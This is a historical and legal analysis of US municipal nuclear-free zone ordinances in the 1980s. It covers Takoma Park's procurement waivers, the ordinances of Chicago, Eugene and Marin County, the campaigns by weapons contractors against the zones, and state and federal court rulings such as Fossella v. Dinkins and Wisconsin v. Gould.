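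Suppose that the police then ask for another General Motors car. They need a waiver, which takes a majority vote of the mayor and council. The council must first make a "diligent good-faith search" and conclude that the city cannot reasonably get what it needs from anyone except a weapons producer. In judging what is reasonable, it has to consider:

- the purpose of the law;
- documented evidence that the product is vital to health or safety;
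- the city manager's recommendation;
- whether another supplier's product would reasonably meet the specification;
- any substantial extra cost that the city can put a figure on, though cost cannot be the only consideration.

A police department could easily show that it needs patrol cars for public safety, but it would have more trouble showing that it needs a particular make if another manufacturer sells a suitable car. A lower price would help its case but would not be enough on its own. The request for a waiver would be stronger if the list ruled out most of the alternatives. Marin County's Peace Commission put both Ford and General Motors on its list in 1987, so a city that followed that list would have needed a waiver to buy a new patrol car from either of the two largest American carmakers.

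The city manager must give the public at least 14 days' notice before the council takes up a waiver, and the council must hold a hearing before it votes. Before 2021, the manager had to notify the committee at least 30 days ahead, and the committee was supposed to help search for alternatives. In an emergency, the city can skip the waiver and make the purchase at once, but the manager must tell the council within three working days.

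A used car may not need a waiver. The code exempts a product if a previous owner, other than the manufacturer or distributor, has used up more than 25 percent of its useful life. If a patrol car has a useful life of five years, Takoma Park could buy a General Motors car from another police department once that department had driven it for more than 15 months. The manufacturer would already have made its sale, and the city's money would go to the previous owner.

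The second part of the exemption is badly drafted. It covers a used product "within one year after it has been put into service" by its previous owner. Read literally, this would exempt a car that someone else had driven for a week, so the 25 percent test would hardly matter for nearly new cars. The drafters probably meant to exempt products after a year of use.

The code is also unclear about what happens if General Motors makes the lowest bid. It does not override the city's other procurement regulations, but those regulations may not "alter or abrogate" its requirements, so neither set of rules seems to take precedence. If the council bought the car without a waiver, a resident could ask a court to stop the purchase, and the judge would have to decide which rules to follow.

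Replacing the police cars is the only purchasing change known from the ordinance's first six years. The Los Angeles Times did not report how many cars the city replaced, what it bought instead or how much it spent. The extra cost was probably modest, because a city that replaces cars as they wear out pays only the price difference between makes. No waiver is known from before 1990. The City of Takoma Park's *Resolution 2012-35* (2012) granted a waiver, after a public hearing, that allowed the city to accept computers for its learning centre.

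## How the zones spread from 1984 to 1990

When Takoma Park passed its ordinance, there were about 30 other nuclear-free zones in the United States, and by June 1990 there were 170. Nuclear Free America in Baltimore and the Nuclear Free Zone Registry in Lake Elsinore, California, kept track of them. Jeanne Tanase, the Registry's co-director, supplied the total in the Los Angeles Times' January 1987 report *Nuclear-Free Zone Proposed for Laguna*. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* took its figure from Nuclear Free America's newsletter, which published the group's lists. The Center for Innovative Diplomacy, which promoted city action on foreign affairs, printed running totals in its *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy*.

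| Date | US zones | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | 31 | Nuclear Free America |
| Winter 1986–87 | 131 | Center for Innovative Diplomacy |
| January 1987 | 132 | Nuclear Free Zone Registry |
| Early 1988 | 150 | Donnay and Averbeck of Nuclear Free America |
| November 1989 | More than 160 | Nuclear Free America |
| June 1990 | 170 | Center for Innovative Diplomacy |

The list grew by about 34 zones a year until January 1987 and by about 11 a year after that. One likely reason is that most towns where a declaration was uncontroversial had already made one. US-Soviet relations were also improving, which may have made the cause seem less urgent, and weapons contractors were funding campaigns against some of the later measures.

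These totals combine very different measures. Tanase's figure covered both ordinances and resolutions, so New York City's nonbinding resolution counted as much as Chicago's ordinance, under which violators could be jailed. Nuclear Free America's list included measures that, like Fresno's, depended on a Soviet city doing the same. Donnay and Averbeck estimated that about half the zones had no legal force. Only about fifteen, fewer than one in ten, barred contracts with weapons makers.

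Campaigners had found only 170 American zones by the summer of 1990, even though they had good reason to count generously. Later accounts can overstate the movement's size. A 2017 article from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, for example, put the number of American zones in the "hundreds".

Nuclear Free America wanted more of the measures to be binding. By 1984 it was urging local groups to take more concrete steps, such as stopping their governments from doing business with weapons contractors. But even a binding ordinance could apply to very little, as Chicago found.

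### Chicago's ordinance of 1986

Media Burn Archive's *David Orr, Mayor for 8 Days and County Clerk for 28 Years* calls Chicago the largest nuclear weapon-free zone in the country, which is right only if one excludes New York, whose resolution was nonbinding. Orr, then an alderman, worked on the ordinance with Mayor Harold Washington. The council passed it unanimously, which was rare in those years because the council was so divided.

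The main opposition came from outside the city. The governor of Illinois, James Thompson, called the proposal "stupid and un-American". He said he had thought the people of Illinois wanted a greater share of defence spending, and pointed out that the state could not build ships. His complaint was partly about jobs, as Draper's had been in Cambridge, but these were jobs from contracts that Illinois might win in future.

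The City of Chicago's *Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* ordinance banned anyone from starting to design, produce, deploy, launch, maintain or store nuclear weapons or their components in the city. Anyone already doing such work had two years to stop. Each violation carried a fine of $1,000 and up to 30 days in jail, and each day counted as a separate violation.

The definitions were narrow. A component had to be "specifically designed to be installed in" a nuclear weapon and to contribute to its operation, so an ordinary electronic part would not have counted even if it ended up in a warhead. Guidance and propulsion systems counted only if using the weapon destroyed them or made them useless, which would have covered a missile's engine but not a bomber that could fly home. The council also exempted basic research, nuclear medicine, consumer products such as smoke detectors, and any speech protected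 by the First Amendment. A university would have had much less to object to in this text than in the Cambridge act.

Chicago's council excluded the federal government from the ordinance's definition of a "person" and separately exempted the government's "direct activities", but specified that these did not include the actions of independent contractors. The armed forces could therefore have stored a warhead in the city without breaking the ordinance, but a private company that built one there for them would have broken it. The exemptions kept the city from giving orders to the military, but the ordinance still conflicted with national defence policy, because private companies make nuclear weapons only for the government.

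Chicago was slow to check whether anyone was doing the work it had banned. In spring 1988, at about the time the two-year grace period ended, the Center for Innovative Diplomacy reported that the city's Peace Commission had "finally" begun research on the zone. By early 1990 the commission had surveyed more than 300 federal contractors and found no weapons work, and *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* concluded that the Chicago law was "wholly symbolic".

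That is probably right, though the survey is weaker evidence than it looks. If the firms answered for themselves, any firm that said yes after the grace period would have been admitting to an offence punishable by jail. A firm that supplied general-purpose parts could also truthfully say no, because the definitions were narrow. The survey does show that the ordinance did not force any known employer to close or move, which helps explain why it had so little local opposition.

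In the same ordinance, Chicago placed a more practical restriction on itself. It declared that planning for a nuclear attack was "futile and dangerous" and refused to join any civil-defence or evacuation programme meant only for nuclear war, though other emergency planning could continue. British zone councils had used the same tactic against the Hard Rock exercise. Such a refusal could matter even in a city without a weapons factory, because the federal government relied on local officials to carry out its evacuation plans.

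Chicago did not restrict its own purchasing, however, so it could keep buying from General Motors and other manufacturers that Takoma Park was trying to avoid.

### Enforcement in Eugene and Marin County

A measure in Eugene, Oregon, was more elaborate than Chicago's. It provided for a Nuclear Free Zone Board, notification procedures, a commemoration day and lawsuits by citizens. In autumn 1986 the Eugene City Council voted five to four, with the mayor in the majority, for a resolution that apparently urged residents to reject the measure. One speaker said the board would add "a budget problem and a controversy" and that the notification procedures were redundant.

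The voters evidently approved it anyway, because the city was soon discussing how to carry it out. On 12 November, city manager Micheal Gleason said a 120-day delay would give time to analyse the constitutional issues and legal risks (Eugene City Council, *City Council Minutes*, 1986).

Some of those risks did not involve the federal government. Eugene City Council's *Minutes* (1987) record a January discussion of whether anyone could enforce the ordinance. The city's own court might lack jurisdiction, which could leave only the state courts, but a city could not enlarge a state court's powers and might not be able to authorise citizens to sue. The ordinance also let the zone board develop administrative procedures. This might amount to making policy, which the city charter reserved for the council and the city manager.

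A lawyer could have raised these ordinary questions of local government law before the vote. Ashland's organisers had made a similar mistake four years earlier. In May 1990 Eugene's voters decided, by 70 percent to 30, against putting the nuclear-free zone into the charter. Amending the charter might have settled the dispute over the board's powers, since the objection to them rested on the charter.

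Marin County's ban on contracts with weapons makers was harder to enforce for a different reason. The county wanted the companies' products. The supervisors had supposedly stopped purchases through independent distributors in 1987, but in June 1990 Marin's voters rejected a measure to close what seems to have been the same loophole. The vote was 57 percent to 43, according to the Center for Innovative Diplomacy. Either the supervisors' rule had lapsed by then or it had covered less than its supporters thought.

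The same county had approved the zone in 1986, so the 1990 vote was probably not a rejection of the whole idea. Many voters may have been willing to bar weapons makers from county contracts as long as the county could still buy those companies' computers from a dealer. The manufacturer lost very little under that arrangement, because the county still bought its goods and the main change was that the dealer took a share of the price.

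Takoma Park's code eventually closed the same gap but allowed waivers, though the council must vote in public to grant one. In Marin, officials could make an exception simply by choosing a different supplier.

### The movement for municipal foreign policy

The zones were part of what organisers called municipal foreign policy, meaning action by cities to influence national defence or foreign affairs. The main organiser of this work was the Center for Innovative Diplomacy. Three Stanford students founded it in 1982, and one of them, the lawyer Michael Shuman, became its president. The Center for Innovative Diplomacy (1986) reported more than 4,000 members, nearly 1,000 of them local elected officials, and by 1990 it put its membership at 6,000.

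Larry Agran, the mayor of Irvine, California, brought in many of the officials. In 1983 he had started a separate network of local politicians who wanted to end the arms race and move federal money from the military to cities. The two organisations merged, and Agran became executive director of the joint group's Local Elected Officials Project and an editor of its *Bulletin*. Activists and councillors could learn from the *Bulletin* what other cities had tried. Nuclear Free America's newsletter served a similar purpose, but only for the zones.

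The Center for Innovative Diplomacy classed nuclear-free zones as "selective zoning" and named Chicago's a highlight of 1986. Other cities worked on different issues or used different tools. In the winter of 1986–87, the *Bulletin* counted 85 local governments that were selling investments linked to South Africa and 176 that had endorsed a complete ban on nuclear tests. By spring 1988, 57 American cities had formal links with cities in Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration was backing an armed rebellion, and 39 mayors had signed a statement calling on the US to stop supporting the rebels.

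Supporters acted partly because of their own cities' budgets. Sheila Lodge, the mayor of Santa Barbara, California, wrote to President Reagan after voters there passed a measure in November 1987 requiring her to oppose his space-based missile defence programme. In the letter, which the Center for Innovative Diplomacy printed, she pointed out that Congress had ended a $3.5 billion programme of federal aid to local governments in a year when it gave missile defence $3.6 billion. Santa Barbara had lost $1.2 million a year, which had paid for services such as meals for the elderly and firefighting equipment. Mel Ravitz, a Detroit councilman, argued that officials could not meet local needs without large increases in federal spending, and that the money had to come from higher taxes or a smaller military budget.

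This is a good argument for lobbying Congress but a weaker one for a nuclear-free zone. Neither a ban on weapons work in Chicago nor a ban on buying typewriters from a weapons maker would have returned any federal money to a city.

Shuman wanted cities to do much more than pass individual measures. He complained that most of their foreign policies reacted to events and came too late. Seattle had set up an Office of International Affairs with five staff and a budget of $250,000, and he proposed that other cities do the same and spend about $1 per resident. He calculated that if the hundred largest cities each spent $1 million a year, the total would be roughly the size of the whole US peace movement. Each city could then keep a lobbyist in Washington and run its own public education programme. But Seattle's office mostly dealt with trade and sister cities, so similar offices would not necessarily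 have become centres of opposition to nuclear weapons.

Agran's own city, Irvine, was not among the early zones. In January 1987, six months after he became mayor again, the Los Angeles Times reported that no city in Orange County, where Irvine is located, had adopted a nuclear-free zone ordinance. Irvine became better known for a 1989 law restricting chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. A city could find local businesses that used those chemicals, but cities that banned nuclear weapons work often had nobody to regulate.

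### Could many small refusals add up?

Shuman gave the clearest statement of how the zones were supposed to influence Washington. He wrote in the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin* in the summer of 1990 that the zones were meant to raise the "moral, financial, and bureaucratic costs" of continuing the arms race. No single town could stop a missile programme, but if enough towns refused to take part, the government would face more public disapproval, its contractors would lose sales, and both would be subject to more local rules about where they could work and what they could move.

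Different measures added to each of the three costs. A resolution could add to the moral cost with only a vote and some publicity. The financial cost depended on procurement bans and investment rules, which few places had. Rules requiring notice before a shipment, or a sworn statement from each supplier, could add to the bureaucratic cost, but only if somebody enforced them.

Lida Campbell Lenney, a schoolteacher on the city council of Laguna Beach, California, made a more modest version of this argument when she proposed an ordinance in January 1987. It would have banned producing, transporting, storing, processing, disposing of or using nuclear weapons in the city, punishable by a $500 fine, six months in jail, or both. She told the Los Angeles Times that if the government was moving weapons along the coast, it would try to find a way around a nuclear-free zone, though she knew of no such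 shipments through the town. She also hoped that if enough local people made a statement, "the message will eventually reach the federal level". Another councillor, Robert Gentry, called the measure "one more voice" and accepted that the town could not rid the world of nuclear weapons alone.

Her colleagues' objections were mostly practical. Dan Kenney asked whether the city would give a "$500 ticket" to a tank carrying a nuclear weapon through town, and called the ordinance essentially unenforceable. The mayor, Neil Fitzpatrick, said he could probably support a resolution endorsing the idea but would oppose making it law. The Los Angeles Times' *Laguna Council Postpones Vote on Proposed Nuclear-Free Zone* reports that Lenney asked for a delay after three members said they would vote no. The town had unanimously removed all references to nuclear war from its emergency plan in 1984, so the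 council was willing to make a gesture against nuclear weapons, but it was reluctant to pass a law that its police could not enforce against the people most likely to break it.

Other critics said that the zones cost too much. In Eugene, they objected to paying for a board. Barring businesses from selling to a city also leaves it with fewer bidders, which can raise prices. The charges that the zones were costly and that they were empty gestures could both be fair, but of different measures, because a law that changed nothing would cost almost nothing. A declaration with road signs was cheap and had little direct effect, while a serious procurement ban could have some effect because it made the city give up products or suppliers it would otherwise have chosen.

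The broadest objection was that cities had no business in foreign policy. Peter Spiro made this case in a 1988 article, which the Center for Innovative Diplomacy reprinted with a reply from Shuman. Spiro was a recent law graduate who had become a special assistant to the State Department's legal adviser, but he was writing for himself. He thought a country needed to speak with one voice to other governments, and could not if every dissenting city acted on its own views. He wanted the federal government to take a few cities to court, starting with less controversial measures, and expected the rest to give up once a court struck down one law.

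Spiro's argument applies more strongly to some measures than to others. A city that bans missile production can affect the defence of people who had no vote there. A town's choice of office equipment, however, seems unlikely to confuse a foreign government about American policy. Shuman accepted that cities should not break specific national laws, but he thought they otherwise had a right to decline to take part in making nuclear weapons.

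His frankness about the aim caused a problem for the movement's lawyers. In 1985 the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy had advised cities to base their ordinances on the police power, as measures to protect local health and safety and not merely as attempts to influence national policy. Shuman thought this "charade" had failed and wanted cities to openly defend their right to take part in foreign policy. It was hard to explain why a city with no weapons work needed a zone to protect local health, but admitting that the purpose was to change national policy gave opponents an argument to use in court.

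### The contractors' response

Lobbying by weapons contractors was some evidence that the stronger measures were having an effect. In March 1990 Nuclear Free America released leaked memoranda from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group. According to the Center for Innovative Diplomacy, they described meetings with Donald Atwood, the deputy defence secretary, and James Watkins, the energy secretary, at which the association lobbied for federal action against the zones. It wanted the departments to issue regulations that would override local laws, and President Bush to issue an executive order, which could take effect without waiting for public comment. It welcomed the federal lawsuit against Oakland but did not think the suit alone would protect contractors.

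The association described the newer zone laws as "much more onerous and restrictive" than earlier ones, which people had considered mostly symbolic. That supports Shuman's theory, but only for a small part of the movement, because the industry was worried by laws with practical requirements, and most of the 170 zones had no such requirements. The contractors may also have worried more about future laws than about sales they had already lost, since even fifteen local governments would have been a minor market for firms of that size.

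Alameda County, across the bay from San Francisco, put a measure on the June ballot that would have created a nuclear-free zone. It would have prohibited the design and presence of nuclear weapons, banned the use of reactors and stopped the county from doing business with weapons makers. Three cities in the county, Berkeley, Hayward and Oakland, had already declared zones. The county also contained the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons. Chuck Johnson, Nuclear Free America's executive director, said that a direct challenge to Livermore would have made national news and helped to spread the zones around the country.

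Opponents spent more than $600,000, including $105,000 from General Electric, and supporters spent $55,000. AT&T and Rockwell International, which had both helped pay for the 1983 campaign in Cambridge, contributed again. Besides citing the threat to weapons work, opponents attacked the cost of a 15-member elected commission that the measure would have created. They also claimed that the exemption for medical uses of radioactive material was so ambiguous that cancer patients might be denied treatment. The local medical society urged a no vote.

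The measure lost by 145,674 votes to 71,047, or about 67 percent to 33, a heavier defeat than in Cambridge. The money surely helped the opposition, but it is hard to say how much, because the measure also included a new public body and a disputed medical clause that opponents could campaign against. On the same day, voters in Nevada County approved a zone.

Johnson advised activists to expect to be outspent from then on, and to go to the ballot only with "a very simple measure" that already had broad public support. This was sensible advice for winning elections, but it also encouraged campaigners to return to the kind of declaration that the contractors had been content to ignore.

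## State court rulings and legal arguments, 1983 to 1988

Before the federal government sued Oakland in 1989, courts had said very little about nuclear-free zones. Lawyers attacking or defending the zones had to rely on cases about power plants, a naval base, nerve gas and a state's purchasing rules.

### Radiation, money and motive

*California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) traces the power-plant case, *Pacific Gas and Electric*, to a failure to plan for nuclear waste. The industry had expected to reprocess its spent fuel chemically, so nobody had developed a way to store it permanently. In 1974 the United States put off reprocessing indefinitely, fearing it would spread material for nuclear weapons, and spent fuel accumulated in pools at the reactors. In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved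 a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste.

The utilities argued that California's ban was a safety rule, and that Congress had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sole authority over nuclear safety. California's lawyer, Laurence Tribe of Harvard, had answered this argument in a 1979 article. States had long decided whether they needed more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers should pay. A plant with nowhere to send its waste could become very expensive, so a state could refuse it on economic grounds. In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government controls radiation safety, while the states keep their traditional powers over need, cost and land use.

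Tarlock approved of the result but thought there was no real distinction between economics and safety in a law like California's. White avoided the problem by accepting the legislature's economic explanation and declining to look for another motive. Tarlock called this a "draftsman's roadmap". A legislature that kept radiation out of its preamble would have a better chance in court than one that passed the same ban for the same reasons but mentioned it. He also warned that judges might not always take such explanations at face value. In interstate commerce disputes, they had already stopped accepting a state's word that its law was about safety.

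Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but would have let California act openly on safety grounds. They thought Congress had reserved for the federal government only the question of how to build and run a plant safely, so a state that feared nuclear power could still ban it. If the other justices had shared this view, a city could have cited health risks as its reason for keeping out a reactor.

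In January 1984, the Supreme Court decided *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.*, a case about an escape of plutonium. Kerr-McGee ran a federally licensed plutonium plant and argued that federal law protected it from punitive damages under state law. Punitive damages are meant partly to change a company's behavior, so they affect safety much more directly than a state's concerns about electricity prices do. The Court still allowed them, by five votes to four. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* explains that the Atomic Energy Act gave injured people no federal remedy, and that Congress had assumed they could use state law.

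*Silkwood* gave cities limited help because it protected an injured person's right to sue after an accident, whereas a nuclear-free zone forbids an activity in advance. The majority accepted that the states were otherwise "powerless to regulate the nuclear industry", as the Environmental Law Reporter put it in its summary of the decision, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984). In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court drew the two cases together in *English v. General Electric*, a dispute over a laboratory technician's claim against her employer. The Court asked whether safety concerns had motivated the state law, and whether the law had a direct and substantial effect on the safety decisions of people who build and run nuclear plants.

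A city could give economic reasons for its zone, as California had. But California's reasons were easier to believe because states had regulated electricity companies for decades, and no city had a comparable history of regulating warheads. Limits on shipments were even riskier legally. At about the time of *Pacific Gas and Electric*, the Court left in place a ruling against an Illinois law that kept out high-level nuclear waste from other states. The lower court had found that the law interfered with both interstate commerce and the Atomic Energy Act.

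If a campaign wrote its measure to avoid stating the real motive, its supporters also had to be careful about what they said in public, and one supporter in New York was careless in 1985.

### The Staten Island naval base

The Navy planned to base the battleship USS Iowa and six support ships at Staten Island, and it would not say whether they would carry nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battleship-base opponents fight to let New Yorkers have their say* reported that most of the state's legislators had worked hard to attract the base. Opponents of the base collected more than 100,000 signatures to put a change to the city charter on the ballot that November.

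The amendment applied to the Board of Estimate, a city body that controlled public land and had to approve the budget. It would have barred the board from selling or leasing city property, granting a permit or letting anyone use a street "so as to facilitate the development of" a military facility designed to carry or store nuclear weapons. It would also have barred the board from spending money for that purpose.

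The amendment's supporters said it would not stop the Navy from doing anything. They argued that the city would merely decline to help, and that the Navy could still take the land by eminent domain, the government's power to take property if it pays for it. On 23 October the trial judge, Charles Kuffner (1985), ruled the amendment unconstitutional and ordered it off the ballot. He thought a base would need so many licences and permits that the city and the Navy would be in constant conflict. Even if the Navy won every time, he reasoned, it would lose time and money doing something it had a right to do.

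Supporters also made an economic argument, similar to California's approach, that the city ought to get the best price for its land. The amendment's text did not fit this explanation. Kuffner pointed out that the amendment would have forbidden a sale to the Navy even above market value, and that the Constitution already required the Navy to pay fairly for any land it took.

Kuffner's second objection was based on state law, which did not let New York cities hold a referendum just to find out what voters thought. Judges had applied that rule to a plan for a city "Anti-Vietnam War Coordinator", which they regarded as a disguised vote on the war. To show that the Staten Island measure had a similar purpose, Kuffner quoted Thomas DeLuca of Mobilization for Survival, the peace group that had backed the Cambridge ballot measure in 1983. DeLuca had told the New York Times that the amendment would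 "send a very clear message to City Hall and Washington".

Kuffner's two objections are hard to reconcile fully. If the Navy could take the land whatever the voters decided, the vote was close to an opinion poll and so not much of an obstacle to national defence. He answered that a measure could cause unlawful delay and expense without changing the outcome.

The New York Appellate Division, in *Fossella v. Dinkins* (1985), upheld his ruling within a week and went further. The judges accepted that the Navy could in theory run a base without any city services, but they found the amendment unconstitutional because they thought the base would run less efficiently. They concluded that no state or local law could inhibit officials from cooperating with the federal government on national defence. Taken literally, this would also have ruled out Chicago's later refusal to take part in planning for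 nuclear war. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* describes the court's test as having two parts, complete frustration of a federal purpose and reduced efficiency. The opinion is harsher, because under it either one is enough to make a law unconstitutional.

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, decided the case much more narrowly. On 30 October, in its own *Fossella v. Dinkins* (1985), it kept the amendment off the ballot because the amendment contradicted a state statute. The statute allowed every city to sell, lease or give land to the United States for military use, "notwithstanding the provisions of any charter", so a city charter could not take that power away. All seven judges agreed, and they said they did not need to consider the US Constitution. They also declined to decide whether the ban on spending could have survived by itself,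 because putting an edited version to the voters would have been confusing.

After the Court of Appeals' decision, the lower courts' views on the war powers had little authority as precedent, even in New York. Lawyers in other states could still use their reasoning, but could not say that New York's highest court had endorsed it. The statute was a problem only for cities in New York or in states with a similar law.

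### Nerve gas in Cambridge

Three months before the New York rulings, Massachusetts' highest court had ruled in favour of a city in its dispute with a military contractor. Arthur D. Little, a research and consulting firm, had contracts with the Defense Department to test small quantities of chemical weapons. It began the work in autumn 1983 at a laboratory in Cambridge, a few hundred feet from homes and a busy commercial area. The building met every federal and state standard.

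On 13 March 1984 the city's commissioner of health and hospitals prohibited the testing, storage, transport and disposal in Cambridge of the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX and the blister agents mustard and lewisite. He made the rule temporary while experts studied the risk. The company sued, and a judge stopped the city from enforcing the rule in the meantime.

A consulting firm hired by the city analysed the dangers but would not call them acceptable or unacceptable, because that depended on what other risks people faced and who benefited. The city's scientific advisory committee did make that judgement. It considered an accidental release "unlikely but not impossible", but found that one could expose members of the public to lethal doses. It concluded that the benefits of the research did not justify the risk, and in September the commissioner renewed the ban.

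In *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), the company argued that a city could not interfere with a Defense Department programme. The majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted that the Constitution gives national defence to the federal government, but not that this invalidates every local rule affecting a contractor. They presumed that a health rule was valid unless there was "hard evidence" that it conflicted with federal law. They found none, because nothing made Cambridge uniquely suitable for the research, and the Defense Department could have the work done in another city or on one of its own bases.

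The company answered that if Cambridge could ban the research, other cities could too, until the department had nowhere left to have it done. The commissioner called this the company's "domestic domino theory". The majority found the argument too hypothetical, because only one other city had considered the matter and no city could pass a rule that would close a military base to research.

The company also argued that a contract with the federal government should prevail over a local rule, since it could not perform its contracts and obey the city. The majority agreed that it could not do both, but they found no case treating a federal contract as federal law and did not want to create one. If a contract had that effect, the Defense Department could exempt its contractors from any local health rule by signing an agreement, without a vote in Congress.

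Arthur D. Little was the only company in Cambridge doing the banned work, but the rule applied to anyone who might do it in future. The commissioner was therefore regulating an activity and did not have to give the company a hearing first.

Justice Neil Lynch dissented because he thought a court should require stronger evidence for the ban. The commissioner had imposed it before receiving any studies. The two studies that came later assumed larger quantities of the chemicals than the company had promised to use, and they estimated the chance of an accident only in vague terms. Lynch did not argue that the war powers protected the laboratory.

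### Why the two cities got different answers

Cambridge's rule applied directly to a military contractor and ended work already under way, while New York's amendment applied only to the city's own board. That difference might have made New York's case easier.

Purpose was one reason why New York's amendment failed in court and Cambridge's rule survived. The text of New York's amendment was about nuclear weapons, and a leading supporter had said that it would send Washington a message. Cambridge's rule covered a short list of poisons that a committee had judged too dangerous for a crowded city. Many Cambridge voters had supported the Nuclear Free Cambridge Act four months earlier, so some people there probably welcomed the rule because they disliked military research. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did not investigate that possibility. It required the company to rule out every conceivable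 ground for the commissioner's decision, which is very hard to do. Kuffner, by contrast, thought he should look behind the text for its "true purpose". A city that drafted carefully could therefore do well before a court like the one in Massachusetts and still lose before a judge like Kuffner.

The measures also differed in breadth. A laboratory could comply with the Cambridge rule by removing five substances, and the city's other defence contractors could carry on as before. The New York amendment would have applied to any street use or spending that helped a base with even one part designed for nuclear weapons. Kuffner expected a series of disputes that nobody could list in advance.

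The courts disagreed most sharply about how to view the possibility that the federal government would go elsewhere. The Massachusetts court treated it as the main reason the city's rule was harmless. Kuffner also thought the Navy might choose another harbour if voters approved the amendment, but he saw that as the danger, because one city's objection would have changed a decision made for the whole country. He compared this to a tail wagging a dog. The Appellate Division added that if every local government could restrict military bases, the federal government would lose its power to maintain an army and navy. The Massachusetts judges had rejected this domino argument three months earlier.

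The Massachusetts court's answer to that argument depended on how many cities were likely to act, and in 1985 it could point out that only one other city had considered banning chemical agents. Nuclear-free zones were harder to defend in this way. Their organisers wanted towns to copy one another and hoped many small refusals would add up, so they could hardly tell a judge that the domino theory was far-fetched. Their best reply, which they would not have wanted to emphasise, was that the zones had in fact stopped very little weapons work.

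The Cambridge ruling was also hard to apply to nuclear weapons. The Massachusetts judges noted that Congress had no programme to encourage private research on chemical weapons, whereas the Atomic Energy Act was meant to encourage the use of atomic energy. If a weapons plant handled radioactive material, a city that objected to the danger would be regulating radiation safety. If the plant made guidance systems, as the Draper Laboratory did, it involved no radiation but also posed little local danger to health for a commissioner to cite. The ruling would have been most useful to a city whose weapons plant used another dangerous substance, such as a toxic solvent or an explosive. But a rule against that substance would have applied to any business that used it and left other weapons work alone, so it would not have made the city a nuclear-free zone.

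In 1990 the judge in the Oakland case reasoned much as the lower New York courts had.

### Can a city choose its suppliers?

Neither state case involved a procurement ban like Takoma Park's. In 1988, Borchers and Dauer focused mainly on such bans because they saw them as the central feature of a "new breed" of zone. They argued that the bans were unenforceable for three separate reasons.

Their simplest argument came from state law. Suppose a city asks for bids on ten patrol cars and General Motors offers the lowest price. If a state statute requires the city to accept the lowest responsible bidder, the city cannot reject General Motors for making missile parts unless doing so makes the company irresponsible. In public purchasing, "responsible" usually means honest and able to deliver what was promised. A city could say that making nuclear weapons is morally irresponsible, but a judge would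 have to stretch the statute a long way to agree. The argument would be weaker in a state that let its cities write their own purchasing rules.

Borchers and Dauer also argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted the bans because the bans regulated the production of nuclear weapons. This argument seems less convincing. A company that loses an order for typewriters does not have to change how it handles plutonium, so the effect on nuclear safety is remote. A purchasing ban could pressure a company to give up weapons work altogether, but losing one small city's orders would not create much pressure.

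Their remaining argument was that the bans intruded on federal control of military and foreign affairs by making it harder for the government to carry out its nuclear weapons policy. This argument is close to the Appellate Division's reasoning about Staten Island and has the same problem of scale, since so few local governments had such bans.

Cities could reply to the two federal arguments that a city spending its own money should be as free as a private company to refuse to buy from an arms manufacturer. The market-participant doctrine gave this reply some support in constitutional law. The Commerce Clause limits the power of states and cities to interfere with interstate trade, but under this doctrine courts do not apply those limits when a government is itself a buyer or seller.

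Two years before Borchers and Dauer wrote, Wisconsin had argued that it was acting as a participant in the market, and lost. Under a state law, a company that broke the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, three times in five years could not do business with the state for the next three years. Wisconsin barred Gould Inc. in 1982, and the company sued. According to the Justice Department (1985), the trial judge did not believe that the state was acting purely as a market participant, and he permanently barred it from enforcing the law against Gould.

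In February 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* Congress had created a federal board to deal with violations of the National Labor Relations Act, and Wisconsin had added its own punishment by refusing to buy from repeat violators. The Court held that this ban was "tantamount to regulation" and that the state was not acting as a private purchaser would. It made little difference that Wisconsin had used its spending power instead of its police power. The market-participant doctrine did not protect the ban, because it concerned the Commerce Clause and gave states no general exemption from acts of Congress.

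Takoma Park's ban resembled Wisconsin's. Both governments barred companies from all their contracts for conduct elsewhere, and neither objected to the goods themselves. Takoma Park's ordinance even stated that the city hoped to influence national policy. The city could argue that it also wanted to avoid complicity in nuclear war, a reason a private buyer might have. But a judge who followed *Gould* would probably have treated the ban as a penalty for making weapons.

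That would not have been enough to strike it down. *Gould* rested on a particular federal statute with its own penalties. No federal agency punishes companies for making nuclear weapons, so a city that refuses to buy from them isn't adding a second punishment. An opponent still had to identify a federal law or power that the ban obstructed.

One could reply that the conflict is worse in the nuclear case, because Wisconsin had penalised companies for doing what Congress had forbidden, whereas Takoma Park was penalising them for work that the federal government had ordered and paid for. The U.S. Supreme Court had also reasoned that if other states copied Wisconsin, each additional statute would further reduce the labour board's control. A lawyer could use the same reasoning against a small city, whose purchases mattered very little unless other cities joined in.

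After *Gould*, therefore, a city could no longer defend a ban simply by saying that it was acting as a buyer, though it could still argue that its particular ban did not conflict with federal law. The ruling did not affect the argument that cities had to award contracts to the lowest responsible bidder. That argument was probably the more immediate risk for many cities, because a company that lost a contract could raise it without persuading a judge that a routine purchase affected national defence.

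### How Chicago's ordinance would have fared

Chicago did not restrict its own purchases, so neither *Gould* nor the bidding laws threatened its ordinance. Lawyers took an interest in the ordinance's other provisions almost at once. *The Legality of the Chicago Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Ordinance* (Weaver, Clayton and colleagues, 1986) appeared in a law journal the year the council acted.

The council exempted the federal government, which avoided the friction with the armed forces that had worried Kuffner. The two-year grace period would have given the government time to find another contractor. Under the Massachusetts court's reasoning, such a ban might have only an incidental effect on national defence.

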